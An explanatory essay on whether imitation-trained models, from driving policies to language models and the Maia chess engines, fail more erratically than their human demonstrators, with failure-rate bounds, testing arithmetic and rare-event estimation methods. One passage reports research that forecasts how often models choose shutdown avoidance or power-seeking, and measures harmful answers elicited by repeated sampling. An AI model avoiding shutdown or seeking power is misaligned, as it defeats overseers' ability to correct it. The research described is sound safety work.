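# Do imitation-trained models fail more erratically than the humans they learned from?

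## What imitation training is and what counts as an erratic failure

Imitation learning is machine learning in which a model learns a task from records of someone, called the *demonstrator*, doing it. The demonstrator might be a chess player whose games a website has stored, a driver whose car logs every turn of the wheel, or a writer whose answers a company collects to train a chatbot. Nobody writes rules for the task, and training measures only how closely the model's choices resemble the demonstrator's. The idea dates back to at least the early 1990s. Bratko (1997), in *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill*, credits Donald Michie with the phrase "behavioural cloning" and lists experiments from that period in which programs copied people balancing poles, flying aircraft and operating cranes.

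A model trained to imitate people can be close to them on average and still differ from them in the rare cases where something goes badly wrong. Two drivers can have the same average speed, following distance and braking even if one crashes a hundred times as often, because crashes take up so little of the time spent driving. In *The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study* (Dingus, Klauer and colleagues, 2006), ordinary people drove 100 cars fitted with cameras and sensors for about a year. Over roughly 2 million miles and 43,000 hours, they had 82 crashes, 15 of which were reported to the police. Suppose each crash involves ten seconds of abnormal driving. The crashes would then account for 820 of some 155 million seconds, or about five millionths of the total. A driver who crashed a hundred times as often would hit something about every 240 miles, but the abnormal driving would still take up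 only about one two-thousandth of the time, too little to change the averages much.

Finer measurements do not necessarily help. For conflicts with a vehicle ahead, Dingus and colleagues found the car's motion in near-crashes "virtually identical" to its motion in common, harmless situations. They could not write a rule that identified near-crashes from numbers alone, so a person had to check the video.

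The question is whether models that copy people well on average fail more erratically than those people do. It matters partly because of an argument that imitating humans makes a system about as safe as a human.

### Behavior cloning, step by step

The simplest kind of imitation learning is *behavior cloning*. It starts with a record that pairs the situation at each moment (for example, a car's camera image and speed) with the action the demonstrator then took. A model, today usually a neural network, receives each recorded situation and assigns a probability to every available action. Training then compares those probabilities with what the demonstrator did.

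The usual measure of error is *log loss*, which Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, write as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the demonstrated action, averaged over the records. If the driver braked and the model had given braking a probability of 90%, the penalty is 0.11. At 10% it is 2.3, and at 0.1% it is 6.9. Training adjusts the network to minimize the average penalty.

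Imitation training produces a *policy*, a rule that maps what the system observes to an action or to probabilities over actions. When the policy runs, each action changes the world and so affects what the system observes next. This loop continues until the end of the *episode*, one complete run of the task, such as a trip or a game.

Suppose that in 100 recorded approaches to a yellow light, the driver braked 70 times and drove on 30 times. The average log loss is lowest when the model gives braking a probability of exactly 70%, so a perfectly trained policy would reproduce the driver's whole spread of behavior, including bad habits. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) also lists mean squared error, which instead pulls a policy with a single numerical output toward the average of the demonstrated actions. Gao and colleagues give the example of a cup that some demonstrators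 grasp by the handle and others by the rim. Averaging two good grasps can produce a grasp that fails, a mistake none of the demonstrators made.

A sampling setting called *temperature* controls how much of the learned spread appears in practice. The software raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. At temperature 1 the yellow-light policy brakes 70% of the time, as the driver did. At 0.5 it brakes about 84% of the time, and near 0 it always brakes. A low temperature thus removes low-probability slips, but it also makes the model err on every attempt in any situation where its most probable action is wrong.

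Training a chatbot on written examples is also behavior cloning. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. The situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which changes the situation by lengthening the text. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) sets out this correspondence and treats next-token prediction as a special case of behavior cloning. The same description applies to the first stage of language-model training, on huge amounts of text by many authors, and to *supervised fine-tuning*, the later stage in which developers train the model on prompts paired with good responses. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) writes the probability of a response as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the log loss of the response is the sum of the losses on its tokens.

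Bratko reports that in early experiments, clones occasionally outperformed the people they copied in every domain researchers had tried. The researchers called this the clean-up effect. A clone can make fewer errors than the person it copies if it drops that person's random slips. These results contradict *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training language models, which says imitation can bring a model up to its demonstrator's level but no higher. Bratko also reports, however, that the clones coped poorly with changes in the task, and that the same method might or might not produce a working clone from given data.

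One of Bratko's cases shows that a clone can succeed at a task without doing it the way the human did. A student, Andrej Zalar, recorded himself balancing a simulated pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right, and used ten seconds from each of two runs as training data. Several of the resulting controllers succeeded. The one Bratko examined closely reversed the direction of its push about five times as often as Zalar had.

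### Why a test on records is not enough

Training scores the model on situations the demonstrator got into. Once the model runs, its own actions help determine what comes next. If a car drifts slightly toward the verge, its camera produces images that a careful driver's log hardly contains, and training has done little to determine how the model responds to them. This is an example of *distribution shift*, in which the model faces situations that differ from those in its training records, because of its own earlier actions or because the world has changed. When the model's own actions cause the shift, small errors can compound over a long run.

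The two common ways of testing a policy therefore measure different things. An *open-loop test* feeds the model recorded situations and compares its predictions with the record. In a *closed-loop test*, the model's actions change what it receives next. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that an open-loop test scores a driving policy in the expert's situations, while a closed-loop test scores it in the situations the policy itself brings about. Open-loop tests can also underrate a policy, because they penalize a safe maneuver for differing from the one in the log.

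*LaWanle* (2026), a paper on driving models, cites a test on 28 kinds of traffic events in which the best of 20 learned policies succeeded in 62% of cases, against 81% for a planner that follows hand-written rules. Better open-loop scores, which are measured on replayed logs, did not reliably lead to more success in this test. Many serious failures begin with a small error that grows as the model keeps driving, which can't happen in a replayed log, so a good open-loop score is weak evidence about them.

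### Three claims inside "more erratic"

Someone who calls a model more erratic than a person may mean that its serious failures are more *frequent*, per mile, per game or per episode. This is the simplest claim, but it can take the most testing to check. Drivers in the 100-car study crashed once every 24,000 miles. A model would have to drive about 73,000 miles without a crash before a tester could say with 95% confidence that it crashes no more often than they did.

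The claim may instead be about the kind of failure, meaning that the model fails in different situations from the demonstrator, in different ways, or with worse consequences. Equal failure rates would not settle this, because a formatting error and a deleted database each count as one failed task.

The remaining claim is that failures are less *repeatable or predictable*. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that average accuracy does not distinguish a system that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. The paper measures consistency by running each task several times, computing (2*p* − 1)² from the share of successes *p*, and averaging over tasks. A system that always solves eight tasks out of ten and never solves the other two scores 1, while a system with an 80% chance on every task scores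 0.36, although both are right 80% of the time. A related measure, *error-incoherence*, is the share of a model's error that comes from variation between repeated runs rather than from a consistent mistake. It is zero for the first system and high for the second.

A low temperature does not guarantee repeatability. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 language models five times on each task, at temperature zero wherever the model allowed it, and outcomes still varied. They attributed this to sources such as rounding differences and server load. A repeatable failure can also be unpredictable, since a model may fail the same task every time while reporting full confidence. They therefore also tested whether a model's stated confidence separated its successes from its failures.

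A system's *rare-failure profile* is the frequency, circumstances, kind, severity, and predictability of its serious failures. A single score would hide much of this. Rabanser and colleagues keep severity out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide the catastrophic harm done by a system that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes that harm in the remaining 1%.

The three claims can come apart, as these invented figures show.

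| | Human drivers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes per million trips | 10 | 4 | 30 |
| Typical crash | Hits a stopped car while looking away | Drives at full speed into an overturned truck | Hits a stopped car |
| Crashes when the same scene comes up 100 times | 5 | 100 | 1 |

Model A crashes less often than people and more repeatably, but its typical crash is one that an attentive person would almost never have. Model B crashes three times as often as people, in a familiar way, and it rarely crashes twice in the same scene. Calling either model "more erratic than a human" is misleading unless we say in which sense. Engineers can reproduce Model A's failure and fix it, but until they do, every car running that model will hit every overturned truck it encounters. With Model B, there is no single scene for engineers to fix.

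### How people fail

The humans in this comparison are not perfectly consistent themselves. In the experiment behind *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, participants faced identical choices twice and sometimes chose differently, which suggests that part of human variation is random.

Many human failures nevertheless have causes that an observer can name. Virginia Tech's *Researchers determine driver risks using large-scale, crash-only naturalistic database* (2016) reports that nearly 90% of 905 crashes with injury or property damage involved fatigue, error, impairment or distraction. That percentage is hard to interpret because "error" is a broad category and drivers in the study were doing something distracting more than half the time anyway. Comparisons with alert, sober driving are more informative. Taking one's eyes off the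 road for a phone or a touchscreen more than doubled the risk of a crash, and driving while visibly angry, sad or agitated raised it nearly tenfold.

Human crashes also cluster in particular situations. Dingus and colleagues found that in almost 80% of crashes, the driver had looked away from the road just before the trouble began. In all 14 crashes into a vehicle ahead, that vehicle had stopped, whereas the milder conflicts arose mostly behind moving vehicles. Fatigue can also increase errors in harmless work. In *Age Modulates the Effects of Mental Fatigue on Typewriting*, the share of words with errors rose from 1.8% to 2.7% among young typists over a two-hour session, but did not rise among middle-aged ones.

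People also catch many of their own mistakes. The same typists corrected about 13% of their words. *Errors and Action Monitoring*, a review of research on human error, describes tests of fast choices in which people could correct most of their errors without an outside signal, and did so faster than they normally responded to the display. Virginia Tech's *100-car Naturalistic Driving Study tracks drivers for a year* (2005) reports 761 near-crashes alongside the 82 crashes, or about nine for every crash. A near-crash also counts when the other party swerved, so the drivers in the study did not avoid all of these collisions themselves.

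### Systems that only partly imitate

Few deployed systems are trained only by imitation. Many developers add *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model on a reward for outcomes instead of on examples of behavior. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes fine-tuning on examples as a common first stage before reinforcement learning from people's judgments of the model's answers. Guan and colleagues expect driving systems to be trained in a similar order, first by imitation and then with rewards for safety and comfort. Some systems also have safety filters.

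Training added to imitation can greatly change the failure rate. Gao and colleagues report on HIL-SERL, a method for training robots that starts from 20 to 30 human demonstrations and continues with reinforcement learning while a person steps in when needed. Mean success was 49.7% for the imitation baseline and 100% for HIL-SERL. Evidence about the finished robot would therefore be almost useless for judging imitation, and vice versa. The same caution applies to the 15 commercial models that Rabanser and colleagues tested, whose developers use both imitation and reinforcement learning. Any comparison with humans therefore has to state how much of the system's behavior came from imitation.

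It also has to state whom or what the system imitated, because the demonstrator is not always a person. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI research assistants, notes that expert examples take so much labor to produce that developers often get them from a stronger model or from the model being trained. In driving, Guan and colleagues describe a method called Learning by Cheating, in which a camera-based policy copies a teacher program that reads the exact state of the simulated world. The policy may copy decisions based on information its cameras cannot detect. Its failures can show how an imitator differs from its demonstrator, but the demonstrator in this case was not a human driver.

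## What a close average match guarantees about rare failures

Let p_H be the probability that an episode ends in a given kind of failure, such as a crash, when the demonstrator acts, and let p_M be the probability when the model acts in the same world. If the model closely matches the demonstrator on average, the largest possible p_M depends on how we measure closeness. Under the usual measures, the model could still fail hundreds of times as often as the demonstrator.

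### Differences and ratios

*Total variation distance* is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any single event. If the distance between the demonstrator's episodes and the model's is e, then the model's failure rate p_M is at most p_H + e, where p_H is the human rate. This bound is loose when p_H is much smaller than e. Suppose people crash on one trip in a million and e is one in a thousand. Most engineers would call the model an excellent copy, since no event's probability differs by more than a tenth of a percentage point, but the model could still crash on one trip in a thousand. To guarantee that it crashes at most twice as often as people, e would have to be no more than one in a million.

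A bound on the ratio of probabilities is far more useful. If no episode is more than C times as likely under the model as under the demonstrator, then p_M is at most C × p_H for every kind of failure at once, however rare. With C = 2, any failure is at most twice as likely under the model as under the demonstrator, and a failure the demonstrator would never make has probability zero under the model.

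Average training loss does not provide such a C. The ratio tends to be largest where the demonstrator's probability is smallest, and the records contain few or no episodes of those cases. Most networks that choose among a fixed set of actions also give every action a nonzero probability, so the ratio is infinite for any action the demonstrator would never take. Letting the model ask the demonstrator for help when it is unsure can give a guarantee closer to this kind, as a later section discusses.

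### Why log loss tolerates new failures

The average log loss on the demonstrator's episodes is the sum of the demonstrator's unpredictability, which no model can remove, and the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from human to model, written KL(H‖M). Because of the first part, even a perfect model of the driver who brakes at 70% of yellow lights has an average loss of 0.61 per light. The divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of the demonstrator's probability to the model's, averaged over the demonstrator's episodes, and it is zero only for a perfect copy. Since nobody knows exactly how unpredictable a real driver is, a tester can't calculate the divergence from the loss.

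To find what extra crashes cost in training, sort the episodes into crashes and everything else. The divergence is then at least

p_H ln(p_H / p_M) + (1 − p_H) ln((1 − p_H) / (1 − p_M)),

and it equals this amount if the model copies the demonstrator perfectly in all other respects. For a human rate of one in a million and a model rate of one in a thousand, the first term is about −0.000007 and the second about 0.001. The total is 0.00099 nats per episode, a nat being the unit of log loss with natural logarithms. A model that puts the driver's chance of braking at 72% instead of 70% pays almost the same, 0.00098 nats per yellow light. By the training objective, then, a thousandfold rise in crashes is about as bad as being two percentage points off at one yellow light per trip.

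Leaving out something people do brings a larger penalty than adding something they don't. Suppose drivers swerve around an obstacle on one trip in a thousand, and the model does so on one in a million. The same formula with the two rates exchanged gives 0.0059 nats, six times as much. The penalty grows without limit as the model's probability approaches zero. If the model instead adds a behavior that people never show, with probability q, the penalty is only −ln(1 − q), which is about q when q is small. The penalties differ because the average runs over the demonstrator's episodes. Every recorded swerve adds a large penalty if the model assigns swerving almost no probability. Crashes that only the model would cause are not in the records, so they add to the penalty only by reducing the probability the model assigns to ordinary trips.

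The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a related difficulty in fitting simplified statistical models to a network's internal activity. A feature representing "lethality" might reveal a lot about the chance of a catastrophe but be almost useless for describing typical inputs. Including it would barely reduce this divergence, so a fit that minimizes the divergence could leave it out.

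The reverse divergence, KL(M‖H), averages over the model's episodes instead. It is now 0.0059 nats for the extra crashes and 0.00099 for the missing swerves, and it is infinite if the model ever does something the demonstrator never would. It penalizes omissions less. A model that brakes at every yellow light, and so omits 30% of the driver's behavior, has a reverse divergence of 0.36 nats per light but an infinite forward divergence. Nobody can compute the reverse divergence from demonstrations alone, because it requires the human's probability for things that only the model did.

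Even a small reverse divergence does not bound the ratio. The table gives the highest model failure rate that each kind of closeness allows when people fail once in a million episodes.

| Measure of closeness | Value | Highest p_M it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.001 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| KL(H‖M), the part of log loss that training can reduce | 0.001 nats | about 1 in 1,000 |
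| KL(M‖H) | 0.001 nats | about 1 in 4,400 |
| Largest ratio of probabilities | 2 | 1 in 500,000 |

These values are also favorable to the model. The forward divergence for a whole episode is the sum of the divergences at each decision, averaged over the demonstrator's episodes. The world adds nothing to the sum because it responds to a given action the same way whoever takes it. So a tiny divergence on the demonstrator's records limits what happens when the model runs by itself. But a divergence of 0.01 nats per decision adds up to 10 nats over a trip of 1,000 decisions, and 10 nats is compatible with the model failing on more than 99.99% of trips.

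### How many demonstrations would be enough

More data brings the model closer to the demonstrator, and a theorem says how fast. It comes from Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* Their Proposition 2.1 concerns behavior cloning with log loss. Let Π be the set of policies that training can choose from, |Π| the number of policies in it, and n the number of recorded episodes. With probability at least 1 − δ,

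D² ≤ 2 ln(|Π| / δ) / n.

Here D² is the squared *Hellinger distance* between the model's episodes and the demonstrator's. It is computed by taking the square root of each episode's probability under both policies, squaring the difference, and summing over all episodes. Some texts halve the sum, but Foster and colleagues do not, so their D² runs from 0 to 2. Episode length does not appear in the bound. In older analyses, the error could grow with the square of the length, as the section on robots explains.

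Foster and colleagues state their main results in terms of average reward, but a bound on failure rates follows from the proposition by a short derivation:

1. Sorting episodes into failures and successes cannot increase the distance, so (√p_M − √p_H)² ≤ D².
2. Therefore √p_M ≤ √p_H + D. Squaring both sides gives p_M ≤ p_H + 2D√p_H + D², which is at most 2p_H + 2D².
3. Inserting the proposition gives p_M ≤ 2p_H + 4 ln(|Π| / δ) / n.

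A lemma in the paper would replace 2D² with D² in step 2, but the lemma is false under the paper's own definition of the distance. For example, if the two failure rates are 4% and 1%, D² can be as low as 0.0102, and the lemma would then imply that the 4% rate is at most about 3%.

By step 3, n = 4 ln(|Π| / δ) / p_H demonstrations are enough to keep the model's failure rate within three times the human's. For a failure that people commit once in a million trips, a choice among a million policies, and 95% confidence, that comes to 67 million recorded trips. Neural networks allow far more policies, and counting every setting of a million 16-bit weights as a separate policy raises the number to 44 trillion trips. Counting this way surely overstates the difficulty, since many settings behave almost identically, but nobody has a reliable smaller number for the networks in use.

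The dependence on 1/p_H reflects a real limit on what training data can reveal, not just the method of proof. Consider two drivers who behave identically except that one crashes on one trip in a million and the other on one in 100,000. The second driver has a 90% chance of completing 10,000 recorded trips without a crash, so records of that length usually can't show which driver a model is being trained to copy. Training on them may still produce a safe model, perhaps because avoiding crashes is part of the same skill as ordinary driving, but then the safety comes from how the network generalizes, which the theorem doesn't cover.

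The bound also applies to kinds of failure the demonstrator never commits. For these, p_H is zero and step 1 gives p_M ≤ D². With the 67 million trips of the example, that allows the model to fail in such ways on one trip in two million, which is half the human crash rate. A model could therefore meet the guarantee on overall crash frequency even if many of its crashes were unlike any a person would have.

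The most important assumption here is that Π contains the demonstrator, meaning that some setting of the network reproduces the person's behavior exactly. This is doubtful for people, because much of what leads to human crashes, such as a glance at a phone or a bad night's sleep, leaves little trace in a log of camera images and steering angles. A policy that sees only the current image cannot represent a driver who has been looking away for the past three seconds. At best it can spread the resulting mistakes over all similar images, so that they occur at random instead of in runs.

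If no policy the model can learn matches the demonstrator, more data does not close the gap. Foster and colleagues consider a demonstrator who always acts the same way in a given situation, and a class of policies whose best member mispredicts a fraction ε of actions. Under the simplest training loss, which counts wrong actions, the learned policy's reward can fall short of the demonstrator's by on the order of ε times the length of the episode, however many demonstrations there are. With 10,000 decisions per trip and one misprediction in a million, that would allow about one extra failure per 100 trips. Foster and colleagues also prove a version without the length factor, under a stricter measure of how far the class is from the demonstrator.

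The theorem also assumes that training finds the policy with the lowest loss, and that the model runs in the same environment where the demonstrations took place. The guarantee no longer applies if the sampling temperature is lowered after training, which may make the model's behavior better or worse.

Foster and colleagues tested the theory with neural networks as demonstrators and imitators of the same architecture, so its main assumption held by construction. The imitator's shortfall did not grow noticeably with episode length in a simulated walking task or an Atari game. It did grow in a task of closing nested brackets in the right order, which they attribute to the more complex network that longer sequences require. These experiments support the mathematics, but they involved no humans, so they can't show how far a human lies outside the imitator's model class.

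### How much testing a low failure rate requires

If theory cannot guarantee a low p_M, one can try to measure it, but the same arithmetic makes this difficult. A system with failure probability p has a (1 − p)^N chance of completing N independent trials without a failure. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate after N trials with no failure is therefore about 3/N, which is known as the *rule of three*. The earlier figure of 73,000 crash-free miles is an application of this rule. To show with 95% confidence that a car crashes at most once per million miles, it must drive about 3 million miles without a crash. If it crashes once, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million.

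The test is hard to pass. A car that averages exactly one crash per million miles would complete 3 million miles without a crash only 5% of the time, and a car ten times as safe would do so 74% of the time. The calculation also assumes that the test miles resemble later driving and that the software stays the same, so strictly speaking the count restarts with every update.

The human crash rate is also uncertain. *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) puts the average driver at 1.86 crashes per million miles. The crashes in the 100-car study come to 41 per million miles, or about 7.5 counting only those reported to the police. Much of the spread presumably comes from what each source counts as a crash. Depending on the rate used, the length of the test ranges from 73,000 miles to 1.6 million, a factor of 22.

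### Making dangerous situations common

Testers can shorten the test by simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur in real traffic and correcting for the difference afterwards. Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously once per 100,000 miles of real traffic. If the simulator makes this happen once per 100 miles, the tester counts each resulting crash as one thousandth of a crash. The weight is the event's real probability divided by its probability in the simulator. This technique, called *importance sampling*, gives the right rate on average and can require far fewer miles.

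TeraSim is a traffic simulator built for this purpose. Its cars, cyclists and pedestrians follow a model of recorded human driving. Sun and colleagues then add a list of dangerous events, each with a trigger, a behavior and a probability. For example, a driver who comes within 20 meters of a vehicle moving at least 5 meters per second slower may fail to brake. They calibrate the probabilities so that the overall crash rate matches real statistics, and a program trained by reinforcement learning controls when the events become more frequent. They report that the approach speeds up crash-rate estimation by 1,000 to 100,000 times, a figure they take from earlier papers and do not measure again.

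Sun and colleagues demonstrated their method on the planning software of Autoware, an open-source driving system, over about 6,000 simulated episodes. They gave the planner the exact positions of everything around it, so perception errors played no part. It crashed 4.16 times per thousand miles, about 2,000 times the human rate. In one crash involving the full system, a car cut in front of the automated vehicle, which braked to a halt and then pulled away so slowly that the car behind hit it. The method clearly finds failures, but a system that crashes every 240 miles does not need accelerated testing, since a few thousand ordinary miles would reveal the problem. The demonstration therefore does not show that the estimates are accurate when crashes are rare, which is where the method matters most. It also doesn't bear on imitation, since the researchers did not set out to compare a clone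 with its demonstrator.

An accelerated test depends on the simulated traffic being accurate in the situations it stages most often. If real drivers brake harder after a cut-in than simulated drivers do, a longer run makes the estimate more precise without correcting the error. The estimate also leaves out failures that begin with an event not on the test's list, such as an overturned truck. Simulated drivers are themselves imitations of people, so the test relies on a good answer to the question it is supposed to settle.

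Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to language models. They drew answers from versions of a model altered to misbehave more often, and weighted each answer by how probable it is under the original model. Their estimates matched those from plain repeated sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

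Plain sampling had already shown why a single answer per question is a poor test. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five models with safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most probable answer to each, 1.6% of the requests produced harmful content. With 10,000 samples per request at temperature 1, 74% did so at least once. Llama answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B when both had few attempts per request, but more after about a thousand.

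When Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase the requests without trying to trick the model being tested, the estimated risk of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it went from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. The lower figure depends entirely on the estimation method, because 10,000 ordinary samples can't confirm a probability far below one in ten thousand. The method also requires access to the model's weights and a second model that can reliably recognize harmful answers.

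### Extrapolating from the riskiest cases

Another way to reduce testing is to extrapolate from uncommon failures to very rare ones. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that a query has some probability of producing a bad answer even if none appears in the test. They estimate this probability for every test query, keep the ten highest estimates, and use them to predict how the highest probability, p, grows with the number of queries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that −ln(−ln p) should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit a line to the ten points and extend it.

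Along the line, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of a bad answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-100,000 chance. The line then predicts a chance of about 7 in 100,000 for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and about 3 in 10,000 for the riskiest of 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on versions of Claude, using queries that asked for instructions for making dangerous substances. They mostly used the probability that the model would produce a particular harmful text as a stand-in for harmful answers in general. When they used 900 queries to forecast behavior over 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, but the average error across all combinations of test and deployment size was about fiftyfold.

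Their comparison method fits a bell curve to the risk scores of all the queries and predicts the extremes from that, so it judges rare failures by average behavior. It underestimated the worst risk 72% of the time, against 34% for the method that uses only the ten riskiest queries. In a separate test on choices such as avoiding shutdown or seeking power, they forecast how often an instruction to the model would lead it to pick the bad option. On average, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 with the top-ten method and more than 10,000 with the bell curve.

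The forecasts assume that the queries in use come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails when attackers adapt to the model or users find new applications for it. A line fitted to only the ten riskiest queries is also noisy, and it may not predict failures whose cause none of those queries share. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in queries, whereas a popular model handles billions of queries a day.

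Angell and colleagues later removed one weakness by replacing the stand-in text with their own estimates of harmful answers in general. Using 30% of 7,725 rephrased requests, they predicted the worst risk among the remaining 70% well. But that is a much shorter extrapolation, and both sets contained rewordings of the same requests.

### Looking inside the network

Importance sampling works poorly when nobody can find an input that triggers the failure. The Alignment Research Center, a research group, has therefore tried to estimate rare failures from a network's internal *activations*, the numbers each layer computes and passes to the next. Its method starts with a probability distribution over inputs and approximates the resulting distribution of activations one layer at a time, for instance as a multidimensional bell curve, until it reaches a probability for the catastrophic output. In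 one of the group's examples, a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active together, and each is active on one input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability is one in 10⁴⁰, which is too rare to find by sampling. If they always occur together, it is one in 100. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how well the method captures the relations between features.

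In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) ran the first tests of rare-output estimation methods on language models. They used very small models, with one, two or four layers, and estimated how often a random input makes a particular unlikely token the model's most probable next token. The true probabilities lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. To measure them, Wu and Hilton ran each model on more than 4 billion inputs for each of eight types of text. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs.

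The better of the two activation methods splits every recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts and pairs each first part with each second part. This turns 65,000 real samples into 4 billion synthetic ones, but it assumes that the parts are independent. The method beat ordinary sampling, but importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the token, did better still. The Alignment Research Center likewise reported that its approach had not yet surpassed importance sampling.

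Later work has changed the ranking. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out that Wu and Hilton used the true probabilities to adjust every method's estimates before scoring them. A developer would not have those probabilities. Without the adjustment, the search methods often returned zero for the rarest outputs because they had found no triggering input. The pairing method avoided zeros but gave estimates that were too high, most of all for the rarest outputs.

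Parulekar and Liu introduced a method that reaches a rare event through a series of more likely steps. For instance, nine steps with a probability of one in ten each give a combined probability of one in a billion. The method starts from typical activations, keeps those closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them and repeats. When over- and underestimates counted about equally, it beat all the earlier methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with the pairing method on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, the pairing method beat it because the pairing method tended to overestimate. A developer deciding whether to release a system might well prefer the pairing method for that reason.

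The Alignment Research Center's own work has since succeeded in a simpler setting. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculate a network's average output from its weights, without running any inputs through it. On networks with four hidden layers, each 256 units wide, their best methods beat ordinary sampling with the same amount of compute, in some cases by a factor of more than 100, and the advantage grew as the event being estimated became rarer. These networks were untrained, with random weights, and the inputs were random noise. Training creates the sort of relations between features that make the calculation hard, so it is an open question how much of the advantage would remain in a network that imitates people.

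The two studies of language models concern a single token, chosen without randomness, in response to inputs drawn from a formula. A crash or a harmful plan involves many decisions and depends on how the world responds. Even a perfect estimate would give only p_M. Researchers can run a small network 4 billion times to learn how often it fails, but they can't do that with a driver, so they still have to estimate p_H by counting human failures.

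## Chess models trained on human games

Chess is one of the few activities in which researchers can count millions of human failures. People played more than a billion games online in 2019, and the websites store every move and the time spent on it. Each player has a rating that rises with wins and falls with losses. On Lichess, the free website that supplies most of the data, the average rating is about 1500, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% of the available points against them.

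Chess programs called *engines* have played better than any human since about 2005, so an engine can estimate how much a move reduced a player's chance of winning. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) defines a *blunder* as a move that lowers the player's probability of winning by at least 10 percentage points. Researchers can give a model the positions that people faced and use the same engine to score the model's moves and the people's. People blunder more in some circumstances than in others, so a faithful copy would have to match more than their overall blunder rate. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) relates the human blunder rate to the difficulty of the position, the player's skill and the time available.

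### The Maia models

The best-known imitators of human chess are the Maia models. The first version was a set of nine neural networks, each trained by behavior cloning on 12 million Lichess games between players in a different 100-point rating range, together covering ratings from 1100 to 1999. Their developers measured *move-matching accuracy*, the share of positions in which the model's most probable move is the one the human played. Maia reached almost 53%. Websites usually produce weak computer opponents by letting an engine look only a few moves ahead, and versions of the engine Stockfish limited in this way scored 33% to 41%. Such an engine may lose as often as a weak human player but choose quite different moves.

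Maia-2 (2024) replaced the nine networks with one that takes the players' ratings as an input. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes Maia-3, which matches 57.1% of human moves. Even a perfect model of players at a given rating would fall well short of 100%, because those players often choose different moves in the same position.

Move-matching accuracy is an average over mostly ordinary moves, so it is a poor measure of how well a model predicts blunders. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that Maia was less accurate on worse human moves, although it still predicted large errors better than the engine they compared it with. Their test excluded moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. Monroe and colleagues cut each game in Maia-3's training data from the point where a player first falls below 30 seconds, which removes the part of the game where people play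 worst.

### Errors that vanish and errors that become certain

A model trained on weak players' games can play better than any of them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (*Transcendence*, 2024) trained small networks on text records of Lichess games, using only players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. They measured each network's rating over 300 games against Stockfish at three strengths. At a temperature of 0.001, where the model almost always plays its most probable move, the networks trained on players up to 1000 and up to 1300 performed at about 1500. The network trained on players up to 1500 did not surpass the players it learned from.

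Zhang and colleagues explain the gain as a majority vote. A model trained on many players' games learns how often they play each move. If it draws its moves at those frequencies (temperature 1), its expected result in any position is the average of the players' expected results. They prove that such a model can't outperform the best player in its data, assuming that every player is equally likely to have supplied each move. At a low temperature, the model plays the move that most players prefer, and over a whole game these moves can be better than any one player's.

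Suppose 10% of players blunder in one kind of position and the other 90% all play the same good move. In another kind, 60% make the same tempting mistake. The table shows how often a perfectly trained model would blunder, including on a mixture of 95 positions of the first kind and 5 of the second.

| | Human players | Model, temperature 1 | Model, temperature 0.5 | Model, temperature near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
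| 10% of players blunder | 10% | 10% | 1.2% | 0% |
| 60% of players blunder | 60% | 60% | 69% | 100% |
| Mixture of 95 and 5 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 4.6% | 5% |

Near temperature 0, the model stops making random errors and blunders less than half as often as people do. But in positions where people tend to make the same mistake, it makes that mistake every time. The model is therefore less erratic than people in two ways: its failures are rarer and more repeatable. It is also easier to exploit, because an opponent who finds one of these positions can win from it repeatedly.

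A move wins the vote if it gets more votes than any other move, so the model blunders only when enough players make the same blunder. If 60% of players blunder but divide evenly among three different blunders, while the other 40% agree on the right move, the model plays the right move every time. But a blunder that attracts only 10% of players wins if the other 90% divide evenly among a dozen good moves.

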